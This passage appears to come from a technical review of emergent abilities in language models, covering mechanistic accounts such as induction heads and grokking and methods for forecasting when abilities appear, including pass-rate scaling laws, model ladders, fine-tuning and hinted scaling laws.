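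Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that models did much better than the formula implies. The models carried out jobs in simulated software systems by calling APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. One job was to renew an expired access token and then fetch a reading. The models did such jobs either as single subtasks or in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. By the formula, it should have completed about 35% of the longest chains (0.949^20 ≈ 0.35), but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step. The researchers also think that a model that can handle the early parts of a job can usually handle the later parts, so failures cluster in certain jobs instead of occurring at random. A forecaster who knew the exact success rate on single subtasks and applied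 the formula would have predicted about half the actual success rate on the longest chains.

### Whether partial credit would have given a warning

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei replied to the Stanford paper that for many tasks only the whole answer counts. For example, giving partial credit for answering 37 to 15 + 23 is of little use in testing whether a model can add. CSET likewise points out that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. The Stanford team never denied that users may need the whole answer right. That need is a good reason to take jumps in exact match seriously, but it does not show that the jumps were unpredictable, because developers could still have used a steadily improving partial score to anticipate them.

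The harder objection is that nobody had used a partial score to predict a jump before it appeared. CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth measures after seeing the jumps. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that such measures could predict exact-match scores. He granted that a finer range of model sizes might turn a jump into a smooth curve, but the small models' scores would still be flat, and extending a flat line would not predict the later rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

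In a LessWrong debate about the paper, one commenter objected that you can always find a measure that smooths out a jump in hindsight. Another replied that testers might naturally have thought of partial credit without knowing about any jumps, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most tests. The critic later asked, reasonably, what anyone had successfully predicted with these measures since researchers first proposed them.

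GPT-3's addition scores give an idea of how much the formula would have helped. The forecaster of 2020 knows that the models with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 0.9% (an assumed figure) and 8%. Converting these scores into losses, extending the losses as a power law and converting back gives a forecast of 41% for the model with 175 billion parameters. The true score was 80%, so this forecast is only about half as high as it should be, though it is closer than the 20% from a straight line. If the smaller model had scored 0.1% instead, the forecast would have been 62%, so the result depends heavily on a score too close to zero for a small test to measure. Later researchers have developed the idea into proper forecasting methods, such as the scaling laws for success rates in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025).

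Addition is also an unusually easy case, because the answer clearly divides into digits. CSET contrasts it with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on whether language models help people plan attacks with biological weapons. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours drawing up and scoring plans. CSET doubts that finding a continuous measure to predict the scale at which models become a significant help with such plans would be straightforward. Barak argues that, for many tasks, people may not know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Developers might then forecast a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that were beyond a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

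## The view that some jumps reflect real transitions in learning

Some researchers accept that scoring can produce a jump but think that some other jumps happen because a network acquires a new internal mechanism over a short stretch of training, which changes its behaviour. All-or-nothing scores cannot distinguish these causes, so the evidence has to come from continuous measures such as loss, or from the network's internal calculations. Most of this evidence concerns changes while a single network trains, so it bears only indirectly on jumps between finished models of different sizes, such as GPT-3's jump in addition.

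### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain units called attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the one that the model is processing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns, which they call induction heads. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached another "Mrs". If each word is one token, two heads in different layers produce the prediction together:

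1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head picks out the token that carries this record, which is "Dursley".
3. The induction head then raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

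Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should predict the later token better. In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, briefly became steeper. These measures are all continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the jump.

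The same change produced a new kind of error. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because earlier mentions of "Mrs Dursley" had raised the probability of "Dursley".

Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and the ability to learn from the preceding text. One-layer transformers cannot combine heads from different layers, and they never developed much of this ability. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could do what normally takes two heads in different layers, one-layer models did develop it, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that, in models made only of attention layers, almost all of the ability came from the induction heads.

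They had no such test for their full-scale models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of language models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters and had them predict artificial sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance level and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

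Induction heads are good evidence that real language models can learn something abruptly, but they do not explain why GPT-3 could add at 175 billion parameters and not at 13 billion. The change came early in training for models of every size with two or more layers, and it brought them all to about the same level. A comparison of finished models would therefore show a jump only between one layer and two.

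### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained one network on half of a table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little ability on the test examples until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers named this late, sudden improvement grokking.

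Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, so that a full turn leads back to the start. It does this with five different sizes of angle, or frequencies, at once. Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could go back to earlier stages of training and calculate two quantities:

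- Restricted loss is the loss when they kept only the parts of the output that use the five frequencies. It falls as the circle method gets better.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they removed those parts. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method instead of on memorised answers.

During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary loss on training and test examples stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorised answers and the test loss suddenly dropped. This happened mainly because of weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a network's parameters and so favours the method that needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not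 grok.

The visible jump was thus the last stage of a gradual process, which fits the claim that smooth progress underlies sudden jumps. But test loss gave no warning of the jump, even though it is a continuous measure. The two quantities that did give warning could be calculated only after researchers had analysed the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures this way and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

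Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together, though still sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Grokking can therefore happen with many kinds of data, but that does not mean it is common in ordinary pretraining, where a model usually has far more text than it can memorise.

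### How many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

If networks learn some things abruptly, it may seem odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that what a model learns consists of many separate facts and skills, each of which it has either learned or not. They then make three further assumptions:

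- Some skills are useful more often than others. If the skills are ranked by use, the k-th is needed in proportion to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.
- The model learns the skills in that order, starting with the most used.
- A missing skill adds the same amount, c, to the loss each time the text calls for it.

After the model has learned n skills, the loss that remains above the floor comes from all the others. It is proportional to

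c × [(n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + …]

For large n, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a/a. The remaining loss therefore falls as the power law n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, so loss falls as the same power of size. The size term in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has this form.

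Each step is too small to see on the overall curve. By the same formula, once a model has learned n skills, learning one more removes about a/n of the remaining loss. With a = 0.083 and n = 1,000, that is less than 0.01%.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. As the networks grew or trained on more data, they learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least common, and average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the data to fit it.

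They also examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The average loss of the six smaller models they tested gave a = 0.083. Loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but more typically it improved at several. The researchers suggest that most tokens draw on several skills, which models learn at different sizes. They concede it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

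As a further check, they sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to depend on the same skill and measured how quickly group size fell from the largest group to the smallest. The theory predicted an exponent of −1.08 for this decline, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result is consistent with the theory but too imprecise to support it strongly.

Some details of the theory look wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps, and proposes a variant in which models learn rare skills sooner. The basic idea does not depend on these details. If that idea is right, a smooth loss curve is not evidence that models acquire individual abilities smoothly.

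### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many tasks require several at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied such tasks in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using small diffusion models, which generate images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, and large or small. In principle, a model can learn all three properties from four of the eight combinations, such as a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. To draw a small blue triangle, it then has to combine properties that never appeared together in its training images.

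The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. The score for new combinations stayed low until the model had made progress on all three properties, and then rose suddenly. The model took longer to learn combinations that differed more from the training pictures. Exact match on a three-token answer involves the same multiplication, so this experiment doesn't favour either view. It shows how training produces the smooth improvements on which the scoring argument depends. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

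Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the scaling law and work out what it implies for combinations of skills. They assume that each passage of text calls for a random set of skills and that a model's errors on comprehension questions are proportional to its reducible loss. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 5% of passages.
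2. Join the passages in pairs. About 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, and each pair calls for twice as many skills as a single passage.
3. Make the model larger until its reducible loss halves. Now only about 5% of the pairs contain a mistake.
4. The larger model is therefore at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one was with single skills.

Halving the reducible loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Another tenfold increase in both gives the same competence with groups of four skills. If there are 10,000 basic skills, there are over 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model that can handle a good share of them must be combining skills that never appeared together in its training text.

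In this account, new abilities appear without jumps, and Arora and Goyal say that "slow emergence" would be the more correct term. The account also provides little information about particular abilities, because it cannot predict how fast loss falls within one subject, such as mathematics.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also treats advanced abilities as combinations of simpler skills, but its theory does produce an abrupt change. In this theory, a model can combine a set of skills only if a path of links connects them. Percolation theory describes how such links form clusters. If links are added at random between a very large number of points, every cluster stays tiny while the points have fewer than one link each on average. At an average of 1.5 links per point, the largest cluster contains 58% of the points, and at 2 links it contains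 80%. A model that gained links at a steady rate would therefore become able to combine most of its skills quite suddenly.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies percolation to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. The researchers choose those rules, so they know what there is to learn and how its parts are connected. To calculate a threshold for ordinary text, they would first need a list of the skills it requires and the links between them.

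### A threshold in the loss of language models

Researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University looked for transitions in language models of a more realistic size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese examination and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. This is more a bend in the curve than a jump, but extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted it.

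The researchers repeated the analysis of the two examinations with continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer started to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but until that point it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can reach 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly across the options, without any ability to answer the questions. The same effect could account for some of the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues took as evidence against sudden jumps. The researchers did not try continuous metrics on the mathematical problems, so all-or-nothing scoring may explain the threshold there.

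They measured the value of 2.2 and did not derive it from any theory. It applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, since both affect the loss. They suggest the cause is that the four tests are harder. Scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start, so the format alone is unlikely to be the cause.

### Identical training runs that end differently

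All of these studies leave open whether a second model, identical except for its random seed, would change at the same point. The seed is a number that determines a network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers for each model size, varying only the seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly.

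As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could still see a jump. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A series with one run at each size then has a 57% chance of showing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. This apparent threshold would vary from one series to the next.

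When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the runs still fell into two groups, so the scoring did not cause the split. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared. It came earlier than a single series of runs would suggest, well before the depth at which most runs succeeded.

Larger networks did not always do better. In another experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

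Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers started with openly available Qwen2.5 models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each model size and mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored close to 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above. The smaller models' loss on the MMLU questions split in the same way, but their loss on general text did not.

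A score of 25% is chance level, while a score near zero means that the model failed to give one of the listed options. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the modest skill of answering a multiple-choice question. Relearning it in a damaged model may also differ from learning it for the first time. If large models vary in this way, a developer that trains only one copy of its largest model could at best forecast the probability that it will have a given ability.

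### Predicting when a transition will happen

Researchers have found some rules for how the timing of a transition changes in small networks. On one of the tasks Power and colleagues studied, when the training data covered about 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the time to grokking by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would make it about five to eight times as long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text the model reads at once, so doubling the length makes it take four times as long.

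Theory has also predicted behaviour that researchers had not yet seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. Researchers used this theory to predict that a network could later lose the general mechanism, which they call ungrokking, or learn it only partly, and experiments confirmed both predictions. This success, however, came in networks that do a single task and whose internal workings researchers already understood well.

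Without that understanding, it is hard even to establish that a transition has occurred. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. Statistics on the words it produced changed abruptly early in training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Some of those statistics count correctly spelled words, so all-or-nothing scoring could have contributed to the change.

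Theories do not yet predict when, or at what model size, an ability will appear in larger models. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergence by what happens as model size, data and training all grow without limit, so their definition does not identify the size at which a particular ability appears. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general theory that would predict when a sudden change will come, even for the networks they analysed.

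The quantization model comes closest to a usable rule. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. In their model, a skill that is useful a tenth as often needs ten times as much data and, with a = 0.083, a model about 8.4 times as large. To apply this rule, a forecaster would have to name the skill in advance, estimate how often it would help, and know at what scale models had learned other skills. The rule would also work only for tasks that depend on one main skill, and predicting most of the tokens the researchers examined did not seem to depend on one.

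## The view that abilities can be forecast with a better measurement

When every small model scores zero on a test, a forecaster has no trend to extend. Researchers who think many abilities can be forecast therefore measure something that already differs among the small models, such as how often each one succeeds in thousands of attempts. They extend that trend to a larger model and convert the result into a predicted test score. Converting GPT-3's addition scores into losses was a crude version of this method, and its forecast was about half the true score. More careful versions have done better, though some only for models not much larger than the ones measured.

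### Success rates over many attempts

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first predicted the model's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. That forecast was accurate. OpenAI then tried to predict an ability from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It measured the ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them.

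A small model rarely solves such a problem on its first attempt, but it may do so occasionally if it gets many attempts. OpenAI estimated each model's pass rate on each problem, which is the share of its attempts that passed the tests. The pass rates roughly followed this law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α/C^k

C is the training computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 1% and ten times the computation raises it to 3%. The negative logarithm of the pass rate then falls from 4.6 to 3.5. If each further tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by the same factor, 0.76, the pass rate will rise to 7%, then 13%, then 21%.

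OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

This is strong evidence that some abilities can be predicted far in advance, but it covers only problems that small models could already solve occasionally. The law also predicts the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, while most people want the ordinary average. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90% and 1%, their ordinary average is 45.5%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 9.5%. OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%. It also acknowledged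 that some capabilities remained hard to predict. For example, its earlier models had got worse with size on the betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training details secret, so outsiders could not check the method on the same models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* applied a similar law, with a floor added, to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The fit improved when the researchers replaced computation with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. Even so, the relative error was comparatively large for the largest model, where accuracy matters most to a forecaster, although the researchers had included that model in the fit.

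Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, extended repeated sampling with a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice or has made about 100,000 attempts. Successes divided by attempts estimates the model's pass rate. They trained two series of models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text and code, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of the largest.

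Hu and colleagues first fitted the law to the average pass rate on each test. They then fitted it to each problem separately, because models improve earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. When small models had too few successes on a problem, the researchers also used the models' loss on the correct answer to help estimate the pass rate.

| Test | Actual pass rate, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
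|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the forecast in the first row, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The forecast in the last row was off by 19%. All four forecasts are short-range, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

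The law failed on five of another eight tasks, which asked models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On these five, performance improved faster and faster with model size, even after Hu and colleagues converted pass rates to a scale on which the law predicts a straight line. The other three tasks left too few data points to judge, because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that combining steps that each follow the law cannot produce this acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits overall performance. They suggest that a second, faster-improving mechanism takes over in larger models, but describe their test of this idea as superficial. If they are right, a forecast based only on the first mechanism will underestimate how well larger models perform.

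PassUntil also takes a lot of computation when successes are rare, since a model with a pass rate of one in 100,000 needs about 100,000 attempts to succeed once. It doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to detect.

### From computation to loss to score

Multiple-choice tests need a different quantity, and the usual one is the loss on the correct answer. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to predict the scores of two models in the openly available OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A model ladder is a series of models trained in the same way that differ only in scale. Theirs had 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training data for each. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of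 the computation used for the two target models. The forecast had two steps:

1. They fitted the Hoffmann formula to the loss on each test's correct answers, instead of the loss on general text. This gave a predicted loss for the target models.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. It is flat near chance level, then rises, and levels off near a perfect score.

On four of eight tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within two percentage points of the true score for both models. The average error over all eight was about four points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from model size and training data in one step, the average error was over 30 points.

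Bhagia and colleagues made the task easier by changing how the models answered MMLU questions. In the usual format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter, and models score at chance until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, which gives useful scores for much smaller models. Their forecast is therefore of a different MMLU score from the one developers usually publish.

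The method did worst on two sets of science questions, where it underestimated the larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer ignores. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes wrong options into account, but it made the MMLU forecast much worse. Accuracy forecasts tended to be poor for tests on which a small model's loss fluctuated a lot near the end of training. A developer can measure this fluctuation before paying to train the large model.

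Both steps depend on a stable relation between loss and ability. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined that relation using more than 6,000 versions of models saved during training. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to standard tests. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed a single curve. Changing the size of the model, the length of text it processes at once or the settings of the training algorithm hardly moved the curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network, made little difference.

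Changing the training data greatly changed how loss on general text related to loss on test answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two transformers of the same size on about 8 billion tokens each, one on web pages selected for educational value and the other on a more general collection. Both models had an average loss of 3.58 across five bodies of text, but on the test answers the first averaged 4.04 and the second 4.78. A forecaster who knew only the general loss would have treated them as equally able.

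Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding when they treat models with equal loss as equally able, a relation they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured loss on test answers, not accuracy. The curve fitted just as well on a set of science questions where the Mamba models never beat chance.

### Abilities shared by many public models

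Training a ladder costs money, and most researchers cannot afford one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. These models come from families with different data and methods, so the same amount of computation buys more ability in some families than in others. Ruan and colleagues assumed that the underlying abilities are nevertheless the same, and proceeded as follows:

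1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests.
2. They looked for a few weighted combinations of these scores that would account for most of the differences between models. Three were enough for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone covered nearly 80%. The first resembles general ability, the second emphasises reasoning and the third programming.
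3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a new task from a model's values on these three factors.

Within a family, each model's value on the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training computation. A forecaster can therefore use the factors in place of scale and fit one curve to dozens of models, instead of to the three to five sizes that a single family usually includes.

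Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. They used four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many more models plotted, the supposed jumps were smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where a curve would rise. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much less accurate.

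They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. Four months later they had tested 20, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves still predicted performance on the four tasks well. Success on later models is better evidence than a good fit to existing ones. They had less evidence for their claim that they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. For one of the two agent tests they held back only GPT-4 to check their predictions, and for the other, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

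The method's main limitation is that it needs a model's scores on the eight standard tests. For a model that does not exist yet, someone must first forecast those scores or the three factors. Ruan and colleagues revised their paper to make clear that their predictions did not start from training computation. The method is most useful for estimating how an existing model will do on a test that is expensive to run. Its predictions can also be wrong if some test questions have leaked into a model's training data, since the model's scores will then overstate its abilities.

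### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

None of these approaches helps much when every available model fails completely and loss can't be used to predict when that will change. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss to find the point where scores start to rise. When they first fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, scores started to rise in weaker models, and more examples shifted that point further.

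This gave them a trend that they could observe in models that failed without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the same models on different amounts of data and fitted the law

E = k × (ln D)^a + c

where E is the pretraining loss at the bend, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and c are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will start to succeed without any fine-tuning.

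To test the law, they fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, which included MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the true one. That is a wide margin, since a difference of 0.15 nats separated a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion in another of their experiments.

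Snell and colleagues then left out the more advanced saved versions to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the bend. On the other two tests, it required models trained with about half. They point out that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold range, although OpenAI was predicting results on problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

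The experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that a Llama 2 model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model that large, so the prediction remains untested. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the bend. They also warn that the method may fail on tasks that combine many skills, which a small set of examples may not teach.

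### Hinted scaling laws

The most recent method changes the test instead of the model. A student who can't solve a problem alone may solve it with the first few lines of the solution, and how much help the student needs says something about how far away an unaided success is. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, applied this idea to language models. They gave each model a hint of adjustable strength, H, where H = 0 is the original test. They used three kinds of hint:

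- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution into the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts in the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.3, it hides 70% of them.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution, so that a model could not simply copy it.

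Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. In logit mixing, the program adds H times the teacher's logit to the model's own logit for every token. Suppose there are only two tokens. The model's logits are 2 for the wrong one and 1 for the right one, and the teacher's are 0 and 3. Without a hint, the model picks the right token 27% of the time. At H = 0.5, the mixed logits are 2 and 2.5, and the model picks the right token 62% of the time. At H = 1, they are 2 and 4, and it does so 88% of the time.

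Most of the experiments on small models used Delphi, an openly available series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The smallest was trained with 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and the largest with 10^23. Without help, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solved between 0.5% and 2% of the GSM8K problems. When the prompt included a hint, in the form of the worked solution with half its words masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs solved more than 7%. Scores rose smoothly as the hint got stronger, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

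Giving a model more help had much the same effect as increasing its scale. Suppose a model trained with 10^19 FLOPs needs a hint of 0.8 to solve half the problems, and one trained with 10^20 needs 0.6. Ten times the computation then reduces the hint needed by 0.2. If this trend holds, a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs will solve half the problems with no hint, and a forecaster can work that out from two models that would both fail the original test.

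van Adrichem and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula, which they call the floored sigmoid:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

- C is the base-ten logarithm of the training computation, so C = 23 for the largest Delphi model.
- H is the strength of the hint.
- σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve.
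- F is a floor, which keeps the score flat until the curve rises above it.
- b₁ and b₂ set how much scale and hints help, so ten times the computation is worth b₁/b₂ of a hint. b₃ shifts the whole curve.

The researchers estimated these six constants from the small models' scores at every hint level. They then forecast a larger model's score on the original test by entering its C and setting H to zero.

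### The forecast for GSM8K

The main forecast used logit mixing with models trained on at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the computation used for the target. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the worked solution in its prompt. The forecast used 29 hint levels from 0 to 16 and averaged the results over three training runs at each scale, which differed only in random seed. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the problems, within 3 percentage points of the forecast.

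For comparison, they fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the same models' scores without hints. Its prediction was 13 points too low, about half the true score. Adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs still left the prediction 12 points too low, because nearly all of those models' scores were also close to zero. When they fitted the curve to only the three smallest models, its prediction was too high. Flat scores are compatible with almost any later rise, so small chance variations in the data determine the curve's path.

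The hinted forecast was also fairly stable. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it with nine sets of smaller models, and the average error was 3.3 points. The worst error, 6.6 points, came when the largest model in the fit had used 0.03% of the target's computation. This accuracy depended on the extra training runs. With only one run at each scale, the average error was 10.2 points, so random differences between otherwise identical runs can make a forecast inaccurate even when the method is sound.

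Logit mixing needs a strong teacher that splits text into tokens the same way as the models under test, so the researchers also tested a simpler method that averages the forecasts from truncation and masking. They used Delphi and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. The tests for the post-trained models were AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Across Delphi and these families, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The averaged forecast beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, though many of these shared a target model and so were not independent.

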